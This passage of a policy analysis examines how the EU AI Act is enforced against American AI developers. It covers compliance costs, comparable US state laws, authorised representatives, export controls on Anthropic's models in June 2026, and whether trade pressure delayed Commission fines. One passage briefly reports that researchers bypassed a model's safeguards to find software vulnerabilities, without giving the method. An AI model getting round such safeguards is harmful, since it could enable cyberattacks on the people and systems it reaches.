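None of these figures isolates the cost of the rules for general-purpose models. CCIA attributes about $1 billion of its $2.2 billion compliance-cost figure to the DMA and $750 million to the DSA. That leaves roughly $450 million for all the other EU digital laws it counted, so the AI Act could account for at most that amount.

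Another estimate, specific to the AI Act, is that compliance could make up as much as 17% of the cost of an AI system. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats it from a 2021 study by Laurer and colleagues. The Commission first proposed the Act that year, without separate rules for general-purpose models, so the figure is a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google now spends on documentation and testing. A useful estimate would count only the work that the Act adds, because these developers already test their models and American states now require some of the same work.

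### What American states require

Finn (2026), a lawyer at the US firm Cravath, places American state regulators between the Trump administration and the EU. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are the state laws closest to the European rules for the most powerful models.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
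| Minimum revenue for the main duties | None | $500 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Safety framework | Code signatories give it to the AI Office and publish a summary where necessary | Company must publish it | Company must publish it |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
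| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, whereas the AI Act lets the Commission order an evaluation but does not require yearly audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law, SB 315, as the first state law with such a requirement. It reports that the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits start in 2028.

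The similarities weaken the claim that the EU's safety duties are meant to hold back American companies. State legislators, who have no European developers to protect, have asked the same companies for much the same information. New York will give them less time to report some incidents than the EU's Code of Practice does. California and New York also use revenue thresholds, although Greer treats the EU's use of one in the DMA as a sign of discrimination.

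OpenAI has treated the two sets of rules as partly interchangeable. In 2025 it asked California to accept companies as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the EU's Code or made safety agreements with US federal agencies, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #84*. The request was meant to avoid duplicate regulation rather than to praise the Code, but OpenAI would have been unlikely to suggest the Code as an alternative to American law if it thought the Code was designed to harm it.

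An EU fine of 3% of Microsoft's worldwide revenue would be about 8,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The Commission can also demand access to a model's weights and order a company to withdraw the model. The AI Act adds a copyright duty that the state safety laws lack. An American company could reasonably accept the EU's requirements and still object to its enforcement powers.

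US critics of European rules often oppose the state laws as well. Crenshaw, of the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that a Colorado law on AI would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030, and says the Chamber has used similar methods to estimate the cost of such rules nationwide. This consistency suggests that much of the business opposition is to regulation in general. The charge that European rules are protectionist needs separate evidence.

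### Whether the Commission is harder on American companies

Officials can enforce a fair law unfairly. But a list of fined American companies, such as the one in Trump's July 2026 post, cannot show bias without a comparison to European companies that behaved similarly.

Barczentewicz quotes a 2019 comparison by Dirk Auer and Geoffrey Manne, who wrote that EU competition authorities had fined American companies nine times more than European ones, "excluding cartels". That exclusion leaves out some of the largest fines on European companies, such as those on truck manufacturers. Three very large fines on Google between 2017 and 2019 also raise the ratio substantially. The ratio covers only one part of competition law, and the Commission could have produced it while treating all companies equally if American companies broke those rules more often or on a larger scale.

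Merger control allows a better test. Companies must notify the Commission of large mergers, so researchers can study the deals it approved as well as those it challenged. *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?* (Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick, 2018) examines a long-standing suspicion that the Commission blocks foreign, and especially American, buyers while helping to create European champions. The suspicion rested on a few famous cases, including deals that other countries' authorities had allowed. The paper uses data on more than 5,000 mergers reported between 1990 and 2014 to study what made the Commission more likely to intervene.

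*Can EU merger control resist the turn towards protectionism?* (Bradford, 2023) restates an earlier study's finding of no evidence that the European Commission had systematically used merger control for protectionist ends. That study is stronger evidence than a list of fines because it covers thousands of decisions and includes the companies that the Commission left alone. Some finance research before it, however, had found that the Commission was tougher on foreign buyers when a deal's announcement hurt the share prices of their European rivals.

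The merger study has limits as a guide to AI enforcement. An absence of systematic bias does not rule out bias in a few politically important cases, and the Commission will probably bring only a few AI cases in the first years of enforcement. The data would also exclude any deals that companies abandoned because they expected Brussels to block them. The data end in 2014, before the DMA and before European leaders made "digital sovereignty" a common political aim. Most importantly, the Commission must decide every merger that companies notify, usually by a fixed deadline, but under the AI Act it can choose which developers to investigate and when.

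If the Commission's first two formal investigations are of OpenAI and Anthropic, that would not prove bias, though critics will probably cite it as proof. A regulator that picked two names at random from the 12 developers on Epoch AI's list would choose two American companies about a third of the time, and American chatbots receive almost all European chatbot traffic. A comparable security breach at Mistral or a Chinese developer would be more revealing, because it would show whether the Commission asked the same questions as quickly.

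## Authorised representatives and the reach of EU law over companies based abroad

Because the AI Act covers foreign providers, the Commission can investigate a company that has no office, staff or bank account in Europe, but getting that company to answer or pay is harder. The company must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, which gives the AI Office somebody to contact but no control over the model. US law can also hinder enforcement. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models for 18 days.

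### When the Act applies to a foreign company

A provider places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there in the course of business, which it can do entirely online. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers, supplying a model includes offering access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the provider's computers. A developer in California can therefore come under the Act without having employees or servers in Europe.

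A developer can stay outside the Act by keeping its model out of Europe. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes use in the EU and another company builds the model into a product for the European market anyway, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duties. Staying out is realistic for a small developer with few European customers, but OpenAI or Google would have to give up one of the world's largest markets.

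### What Article 54 requires

EU laws, including those on data protection, online platforms and medical devices, already require many foreign companies to have a representative (Friedl, 2025). Article 54 of the AI Act places the same requirement on foreign providers of general-purpose models (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

A foreign provider must appoint an authorised representative by written mandate before its model goes on the market. The AI Office can ask for a copy of the mandate in an official EU language. The provider must also enable the representative to do its job, which in practice means supplying documents and answering questions.

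The mandate must cover four tasks:

- checking that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and fulfilled its duties under Article 53 and, for models with systemic risk, Article 55;
- keeping a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, along with the provider's contact details;
- giving the AI Office, on a reasoned request, the information it needs to judge compliance;
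- cooperating with the authorities in any action they take over the model, including when it is part of another company's AI system.

Checking compliance is demanding. To confirm that a provider has met the duties on systemic risk, a representative in Dublin would need to understand adversarial tests and security measures at a laboratory in San Francisco. But the representative only has to verify compliance, so the website's machine-generated summary overstates the role when it makes the representative responsible for "ensuring" that the model meets all EU rules.

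The mandate must also allow the AI Office to address the representative "in addition to or instead of" the provider. The Office can then send a demand to an address in the EU, which avoids disputes over whether a letter to the United States reached the right person.

If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking its obligations, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. This could give the Office an early warning, but representatives have little incentive to report. A professional representative would lose a client, and a subsidiary would have to report its own parent. Ending the mandate also leaves the Office without a European contact for the provider when it needs one.

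Providers of free and open-source models are exempt if they publish the model's weights, architecture and information on its use, and if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute it. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. It probably helps some Chinese developers, which release many of their models openly.

### What a representative cannot do

A representative has no power to change a model, withdraw it or order the provider's engineers to release information. The Commission cannot fine it for the provider's breaches either, because Article 101 allows fines only against providers. Under Article 99, however, authorities can fine the representative of a company that provides high-risk AI systems, and the DSA allows them to hold a platform's legal representative liable for the platform's breaches.

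Article 54 does not require companies to publish their representative's name. For the largest developers, a subsidiary is the obvious candidate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all have Irish subsidiaries, and the article does not prevent these from representing their American parents.

An American company with a subsidiary in the EU may still need an authorised representative there. If the American parent develops the model and places it on the European market under its own name, the parent is a foreign provider, even if it has staff in the EU. If an Irish subsidiary has the model developed and markets it under the subsidiary's own name, the provider is already in the EU and Article 54 does not apply. The Commission would probably still argue that the maximum fine should be based on the whole group's turnover, which is usually larger than the subsidiary's, because the EU's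 Court of Justice has taken that approach in data protection cases.

A subsidiary also gives the group assets in Europe that it could lose. A fine on the parent does not automatically become the subsidiary's debt, but national authorities could try to seize money that the subsidiary owes its parent, such as licence fees.

### If a company ignores the Commission

Suppose a US developer with annual turnover of €200 million sells European companies access to its model over the internet. It has no office in the EU and never appointed a representative, which already breaches Article 54. A customer complains, and the AI Office wants to see the technical documentation.

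When the Commission sends a request for information, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline and warn the company about fines. If the company has no authorised representative, the Commission has to write to it in the United States, where the Commission cannot search an office or compel anyone to answer.

The company does not reply. Wilson Sonsini warns that ignoring a request can itself lead to a fine, so the Commission could fine the company without proving that anything is wrong with the model. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. Three per cent of the company's turnover is only €6 million, so the higher fixed ceiling of €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover, applies. The fine must be proportionate and would probably be much lower. The company could challenge it in the EU's courts.

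If the company neither appeals nor pays, the Commission can enforce the fine through the national courts of any EU country where the company has assets. This company has few assets in the EU, so the best target might be money that its European customers owe it.

To enforce a decision in the United States, the Commission would need a court order, and it would very probably not get one. American courts have long refused to enforce other countries' penal laws, a rule that Chief Justice John Marshall stated in 1825. Most states have also adopted a uniform law on recognising foreign money judgments, but it does not cover fines and penalties, and the Commission's decision would not be a court judgment anyway.

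Some American companies have already defied European regulators. In October 2025, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer a request for information. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in a US court, refused to pay. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

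The developer in the example is in a weaker position than Clearview because it wants to keep its European customers. The Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw the model. If the developer ignored that order too, its customers would be building products on a model the Commission had ordered off the market. Many would probably switch to a competitor, and cloud companies with European operations would have good reason to stop offering the model.

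This pressure works best on the most important companies, because a large developer with billions of euros in European sales has a reason to pay a fine even if an American court would not force it to. It has almost no effect on a developer that has already decided to leave Europe.

### US bills against enforcing foreign rulings

American legislators have proposed several bills to stop US courts from enforcing foreign rulings. The bills mainly concern competition rules and online speech, not the safety of AI models.

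| Measure | Foreign rulings it targets | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Protect U.S. Companies from Foreign Regulatory Taxation Act (H.R. 4278) | Digital-market rulings, including under the DMA | In committee in February 2026 |
| Federal GRANITE Act (H.R. 10174) | Censorship orders and judgments | Before the House in August 2026 |
| HOMEFRONT Act | Censorship laws | Introduced on 8 September 2026 |
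| Wyoming GRANITE Act | Judgments restricting protected speech | Passed the state House in 2026 |
| West Virginia bill | Censorship judgments | Introduced |

H.R. 4278 comes closest to covering the fines the Commission usually imposes. According to PolicySoup's *H.R. 4278 (119th) Bill Overview*, it would bar federal and state courts and agencies from enforcing foreign digital-market rulings against certain US companies unless Congress decided otherwise. The official text, U.S. Congress' *Protect U.S. Companies from Foreign Regulatory Taxation Act*, describes these companies as "integral to the national interests of the United States". The bill would also give the president broad authority to protect them, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. However, a fine for failing to document a model might not count as a digital-market ruling.

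The GRANITE bills would do less about fines than their supporters suggest. Byrne (2026), a lawyer who devised the proposal and represents 4chan, explains in *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act* that the bills' "shield" would write into statute what judges already do when foreign censorship orders conflict with the First Amendment. R Street's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* compares the federal version with the SPEECH Act of 2010, which stopped American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that don't meet First Amendment standards.

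A right to sue foreign regulators would be a bigger change. ITIF's *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* (2026) argues that sovereign immunity, which generally shields governments from suits in other countries' courts, leaves American companies without a remedy at home. The HOMEFRONT Act would let Americans targeted by a foreign censorship law sue the responsible government or regulator. Rep. Davidson's office, which announced the bill, cites 197 information notices that Ofcom had sent to businesses with US addresses.

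An American developer might try to use such a law against the AI Act. For example, if the Commission ordered it to reduce the risk of harmful manipulation, the developer could argue that the order censored its model's output. That argument would be much weaker against a request for cybersecurity documents.

State laws would matter less. The West Virginia bill relies on the state's authority to decide which foreign judgments its courts enforce, and R Street doubts that any single state could deter the European Commission. Congress can agree on this kind of measure, at least against an adversary. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The Protecting Americans from Russian Litigation Act* describes a bill against recognising certain Russian judgments, which the Senate passed unanimously in April 2026. But the federal bills about digital markets and censorship will lapse if they have not become law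 when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

None of these bills would stop an American company from choosing to cooperate with the Commission. Export controls can.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. The company offered Fable to the public with strong protections against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer protections, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

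On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). It also threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no immediate, reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

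Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models (iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). He acted after Amazon researchers used a technique to bypass Fable's safeguards and identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor. The company later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

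The department regularly sends exporters private "is informed" letters, which tell them that they need a licence for particular transactions, such as selling chipmaking equipment to certain Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

Lutnick also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that Commerce Department opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 said remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

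On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick for his legal and factual basis, including whether he had followed the required interagency process (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

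Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, responded on 14 June that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that the episode illustrated why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to The News International's *EU commission reviews practical impact of Anthropic decision* (2026). He acknowledged that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns. The EU and the United States were now accusing each other of discrimination. The American order, unlike the AI Act, explicitly treated people differently by nationality, as export controls often do, and governments usually justify this on security grounds.

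Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June, he exempted a list of named organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 30 June, he lifted the requirement for both models, citing Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases (Baran, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic also promised the US government access to its most capable models before their release.

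Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and did not guarantee notice, a hearing or an appeal.

### How the EU eventually got access to Mythos

European officials had been seeking access to Mythos since the spring, when Anthropic first showed an earlier version to selected partners. In May, Regnier said the Commission would secure access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Bloomberg Government's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that month that Anthropic would probably need someone else's approval. Digital Today later reported that Anthropic had told the EU it needed government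 approval to grant access, and that the EU had taken the matter up with Washington.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners did (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)). It had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The export controls lasted only 18 days, so they cannot explain most of the wait for Mythos. The need for US approval may explain more of it, but neither Anthropic nor the Commission has given a full account.

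ENISA's access to Mythos 5 is weak evidence that a provider would comply with a formal demand under Article 92 of the AI Act if Washington objected. ENISA does not enforce the Act's rules on models, and it got access after discussions between Anthropic and the Commission (Newman (2026), in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*), not through a known formal demand. It therefore seems generous to present ENISA's tests as an early example of the Act at work, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* does.

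### What export controls would mean for an EU evaluation

If the Commerce Department imposed the same controls on a model that the AI Office wanted to evaluate, the provider would need a US licence to let the Office's staff use it. Sending them the model's weights would be even more clearly an export. The provider would need a licence even if the evaluators came to San Francisco, because the June order also covered foreigners in the United States. The AI Office could appoint American experts to test the model, but they might need a licence to send technical findings to Brussels.

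The provider would have to either break US law and risk criminal charges or refuse the Commission and risk a fine. It would presumably refuse the Commission. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches, so the provider could argue that its own government had left it no choice. The Commission could reply that the provider should have applied for a licence or stopped selling the model in Europe. The EU's courts have not yet decided this question under the AI Act.

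If the controls also cut off European customers, as they did in June, fewer Europeans would be exposed to the model, so an evaluation would be less urgent. The conflict would be sharper if Washington let European customers use a model but refused a licence for European regulators. The Commission might then order the provider to withdraw the model, on the grounds that a company should not sell a model in the EU that the AI Office cannot examine.

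The AI Office may have no right to evaluate a model like Mythos if the developer supplies it only to American organisations, because the developer has arguably not placed it on the EU market. But Mythos 5 shares its underlying model with Fable 5, which Anthropic sells in Europe. Since the Act regulates models, the Commission could argue that selling Fable brings the underlying model under the Act, even when it is supplied without Fable's safeguards.

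There is no sign that Lutnick meant his June order to obstruct European supervision. The Commission's powers over AI models had not yet begun, and the order also cut off American customers. But it took effect within hours, whereas a Section 301 tariff takes months. A worldwide ban would cost American developers too much to be a convenient way to put pressure on Brussels. An order that barred only foreign regulators from testing a model would cost developers almost nothing in sales, so it is a more plausible threat.

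## What earlier cases show about pressure and EU enforcement

The Commission has not yet decided a case against an AI developer under the AI Act, so the best evidence on whether American pressure works comes from its decisions under other laws. Between April 2025 and July 2026, it fined Apple, Meta, Google and X a total of about €4.7 billion. Trade concerns almost certainly delayed one of these decisions and probably others. There is much weaker evidence that trade concerns reduced any of the fines.

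| | Apple and Meta (DMA) | Google's advertising business (antitrust) | X (DSA) | Google Search and Google Play (DMA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected date | March 2025, then 15 April | 1 September 2025 | Before the 2025 summer break | March 2025, under the DMA's 12-month target |
| Actual date | 23 April 2025 | 5 September 2025 | 5 December 2025 | 23 July 2026 |
| Fine | €500 million and €200 million | €2.95 billion | €120 million | €460 million and €430 million |
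| Share of worldwide turnover | About 0.15% and 0.14% | Just over 0.9% | About 6%, counting X alone | Less than 0.15% each |
| Legal maximum | 10% | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| Reported role of trade officials | Postponement just before the trade commissioner's talks in Washington | The trade commissioner blocked the first attempt | Officials linked the delay to trade talks | None known |
| US response | Criticism | Threat of a Section 301 case | Threats against European companies, then visa bans | Announcement of a Section 301 case |

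### Whether trade talks delayed decisions

The delay to Google's advertising fine is the best-documented case. On Friday 29 August 2025, after a four-year investigation, the Commission told Google to expect a decision the following Monday. Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, stopped the announcement hours before it was due, as Crofts, Vasant and Hirst (2025) reported in *Google's adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions*. He overruled Ribera, the competition commissioner.

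Gail Slater, who ran the US Justice Department's antitrust division, had also asked for a delay, emailing her counterpart in Brussels over the weekend. Her department was suing Google over the same business, and she reportedly wanted to keep the Google cases separate from the trade talks. Ribera's staff declined her request and pressed ahead, so it was the objection from inside the Commission that stopped the fine.

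The main concern was the US tariff on European cars. The Commission was waiting for Washington to make its promised cut from 27.5% to 15%, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adtech Fine on Hold as EU Awaits Lower US Car Duties* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Google's Adtech Fine Delayed as EU Frets Over Trump Backlash* (2025) adds that senior figures outside the competition team were worried about the timing and severity of the decision.

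The Commission denied that Šefčovič had intervened, saying that the investigation was still under way and that it had taken no decision (Agence Europe, *European Commission denies that Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič has intervened*). But Šefčovič came close to confirming that he had used internal procedures when he said on 3 September that using them was "nothing out of the ordinary" (Crofts, 2025, *Šefčovič says 'procedures exist for a reason' after blocking EU's Google fine*).

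The Commission fined Google two days later, without waiting for the lower car tariff, which the US government published later that month. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government on competition, had called the delay an alarming precedent for independent enforcement, and the publicity may have shortened it. Di Sario (2025) reported in *Blackmail or realpolitik?* that other observers thought a short wait was good strategy. Four days made little difference to Google's competitors. The delay matters more because it showed that a commissioner responsible for trade could stop a competition decision that was ready for publication.

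The evidence about Apple and Meta is similar but thinner. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 the Commission refused to delay their cases under American pressure. Ribera then missed her own March deadline. Engadget's *EU regulators reportedly delayed Apple and Meta penalty announcements*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* story, says that the Commission planned to announce its orders on 15 April and had told at least one of the companies. The Commission postponed the announcement shortly before Šefčovič met American officials in Washington on 14 April. A spokesperson said that the technical work was finished but that the Commission had never announced a date. The decisions came out on 23 April.

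The Commission's decision on X was delayed by months rather than days. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023 and reached preliminary findings against the company in July 2024. A year later, three officials said the Commission would miss its target of finishing before the summer break and would probably decide once the trade talks were clearer. "It's all tied up," one of them said, according to The Irish Times' *Brussels stalls probe into Elon Musk's X amid US trade talks* (2025). The article adds that the DSA, unlike the DMA, sets no clear deadlines, which gives the Commission more freedom over timing. The Commission said its enforcement was independent of the negotiations.

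*EU's X investigation under DSA delayed by procedures, not politics* (Newman, 2025) gives a plausible alternative explanation, which is that the Commission was cautious because it wanted to get the procedure right in its first major DSA case. The timing gives this some support. The EU and the United States had settled the details of their trade deal by August, so the Commission could have fined X in September if it had been waiting only for the deal, but it did not do so until December. The two explanations could both be true, because officials who expect a political fight have more reason to follow procedure carefully.

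The case that took the longest, against Google, has the least evidence of political interference. The Commission opened its DMA cases against Apple, Meta and Google in March 2024, and under the law it should try to finish such cases within 12 months. It took 13 months for Apple and Meta but 28 for Google. Part of the gap existed before Trump returned to office, because the Commission sent Apple and Meta its preliminary findings in mid-2024 and did not send Google's until March 2025.

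Google was also negotiating. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes a "constructive dialogue" in which the company began testing new ways to display shopping, hotel and flight results. Such talks take time and can produce better results than a quick fine, but a cautious regulator can also use them to justify waiting. The fine came about a month after the European Parliament approved the trade deal. That timing is consistent with a decision to wait for the vote, but no official is known to have given this as the reason.

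### Whether pressure made the fines smaller

Most of the fines were far below the legal maximum. Apple could have been fined more than €30 billion, but its fine was about one-seventieth of that. In *Commission slams Apple and Meta for breaching the Digital Markets Act* (2025), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the decisions against the two companies but doubted that such low fines would change their behaviour.

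The maximum fine is a poor guide to what the Commission would have imposed without US pressure, because it is meant for the worst cases and regulators rarely come near it. The Commission has to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, and the DMA's duties had applied for only about a year when it fined Apple and Meta. The Commission also has to defend its reasoning in court, which encourages moderation when a law is new. Engadget reports that the orders to change business practices were expected to matter much more to the companies than the fines.

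Each of the four DMA fines was between about 0.1% and 0.15% of the company's worldwide turnover, although Google's came after 15 more months of American threats. Growing pressure therefore did not lead to noticeably lower fines. But the Commission set all four after Trump's return, so there is no earlier DMA fine for comparison, and the Commission could have been equally cautious every time.

*Google fined EUR2.95 billion as EU adtech probe overcomes hiccup* (Crofts and Hirst, 2025) places Google's advertising fine between two earlier ones, €2.42 billion over its search engine and €4.3 billion over Android. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was much smaller at the time of those fines, and the 2018 Android fine was more than 4% of its turnover. Measured against total turnover, the Commission has become more lenient, but it calculates antitrust fines mainly from sales in the affected market,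 and it increased the 2025 fine by 60% because Google was a repeat offender.

Šefčovič's intervention probably did not reduce that fine. Reuters' sources had already predicted a "modest" amount the week before, according to Insurance Journal. Pressure could have influenced the figure earlier, while officials were still calculating it, but no one involved has said so publicly.

The Commission was more obviously cautious about the remedy. It had said in its original charges that Google would have to sell part of its advertising business, and it repeated that view in September 2025. But instead of ordering a sale, it gave Google 60 days to propose its own solution. This may have been a concession to Washington. It may also have been sensible, since an American judge was about to hold a trial on whether to break up the same business, and conflicting orders would have caused confusion.

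X's €120 million fine looks large relative to X's revenue but small relative to Elon Musk's wealth. Analysts expected X to have revenue of about €2 billion in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *EU fines Elon Musk's X €120m for transparency violations* (2025). Six per cent of that, the maximum fine if only X's revenue counts, is €120 million. The article still calls the penalty lower than expected, because a Commission official said that the Commission had also considered Musk himself, whose wealth and other companies could have raised the maximum enormously. "We are not here to impose the highest fines," said Virkkunen, the technology commissioner.

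### Retaliation, visa bans and appeals

On the evening before the Commission fined X, Vance wrote that the EU should not be "attacking American companies over garbage". The Commission announced the fine the next day anyway. USTR made its threat against named European companies 11 days later.

On 23 December 2025, the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible for digital rules until 2024, and the other four were campaigners against disinformation and online hate. Breton called the ban a "witch hunt" (Bahgat, 2025, *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*). The department relied on a provision of immigration law that covers people whose entry could have serious foreign policy consequences, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *State Department imposes visa sanctions for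 alleged censorship*. The department accused the five of organising efforts to make American platforms suppress American opinions.

The visa bans came 18 days after the X fine, but they were not simply a punishment for it. Breton, the responsible commissioner when the case began, had left the Commission more than a year before the fine and had no say in it. The campaigners had no power to impose fines. Secretary of State Marco Rubio presented the bans as a response to a "global censorship-industrial complex", the ABA Journal reported. The Commission condemned them and defended its "sovereign right to regulate economic activity".

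Unlike a tariff, which puts pressure on exporters, a visa ban puts pressure on individuals. An official who hopes to teach at an American university or work for an American company after leaving Brussels might think about Breton's ban before signing a decision. There is no public evidence that any official has done so. In January 2026, a month after the bans, the Commission opened its two proceedings on access to Android and to Google's search data.

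After the July 2026 fine, Trump predicted that penalties would be reversed (South China Morning Post's *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU* (2026)). That had not happened by early December, and neither the Commission nor a court is known to have cut, suspended or annulled any of the fines in the table.

The EU's courts could still overturn or reduce fines on American companies. Apple appealed in July 2025, arguing that the Commission's decision and fine "go far beyond what the law requires", according to the BBC's *Apple hits back against 'unprecedented' €500m EU fine*. Google said it would appeal against the advertising fine. X, its parent companies and Musk brought three cases on 16 February 2026, the first court challenge to a DSA fine (heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*). They argue, among other things, that the Commission had no right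 to treat Musk and his companies as a single business, according to their arguments published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. If the judges agree, they may have to recalculate the maximum fine from X's own revenue in the year before the fine, and the €120 million fine could slightly exceed it.

Appeals against large fines usually take years, and companies can normally provide a bank guarantee instead of paying in the meantime. If a court reduces one of these fines, that will not show that pressure worked, because the judges do not answer to the Commission. Companies have won some recent challenges over which services the DMA covers and lost others. In June 2026, the EU's General Court annulled the designation of Facebook Marketplace, though the Commission had removed the service from its list a year earlier (Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission*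 (2026)). Apple lost its challenges in July, according to the South China Morning Post's *Apple loses challenges against EU rules to curb Big Tech* (2026).

### Why the cases are hard to interpret

All the cases in the table ended in a fine. If the Commission decided not to open a case because it feared tariffs, there would be no missed date, no draft decision and probably no leak. Unlike with mergers, nobody outside the Commission has a full list of the digital cases it considered and dropped. The table therefore leaves out the decisions that pressure would have affected most.

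The expected dates are also uncertain. Most come from anonymous officials or companies, who may have their own motives for sharing them. An official who wants a fine to go ahead, for example, can leak a date to make a postponement embarrassing. Complex cases often run late without political interference, so a missed date is weak evidence of such interference unless, as with Google's advertising business, there is evidence about who caused the delay.

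Threats can also make a regulator more determined. Trump threatened tariffs over digital rules on 25 August 2025, and Ribera responded that the EU was being too indulgent towards Washington. She tried to announce the Google fine a week later. By the time Vance publicly attacked the X decision, cancelling it would have looked like obeying Washington. The Commission was also under scrutiny from members of the European Parliament, including Anna Cavazzini, a Green, who had demanded in July that it act decisively against X.

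The clearest delays followed private discussions, while public attacks did not stop any of these fines. This may be because a commissioner can agree more easily to a quiet request for a few more days than to a public demand, even one the commissioner privately thinks has some merit. Four sets of decisions are too few to establish a pattern, and if Washington's private requests had persuaded the Commission to drop other cases, the public might never have found out.

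### The Commission's restraint towards member states

Political scientists have found stronger evidence that the Commission holds back from enforcement in another area, its legal action against EU governments that break EU law. These cases begin with a letter of formal notice and can end at the EU's Court of Justice. *Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (Kelemen and Pavone, 2022) examines why the Commission began bringing them much less often after 2004.

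The number of formal letters rose from 95 in 1978 to 1,952 in 2004, then fell by 67% to 643 in 2018. Referrals to the court fell by 87%, from 259 in 2004 to a low of 34 in 2016. The decline affected almost every country and most policy areas. Over the same period, the EU gained new members and complaints about breaches reached record levels, so governments are unlikely to have simply become more law-abiding.

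Kelemen and Pavone interviewed 24 people, 17 of whom had worked at the Commission, to find out what had changed. Their explanation starts with José Manuel Barroso, who became the Commission's president in 2004. National leaders complained to him at summits about cases he often knew nothing about, which made it harder to win their support for new laws. He responded by giving his own central department, the Secretariat-General, more control over enforcement. The department stopped sending out new cases in the month before each summit.

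The Commission also introduced a procedure called EU Pilot, which required officials to hold confidential talks with a government before opening most cases. A commissioner had to approve even these talks, and officials could close a file without consulting the Commission's lawyers. One former official recalled the Secretariat-General rejecting cases because it did not want to bother a large country during delicate negotiations over a new law. Over time, officials stopped preparing cases they expected their superiors to drop. When EU Pilot became optional after 2016, the number of cases recovered only partly.

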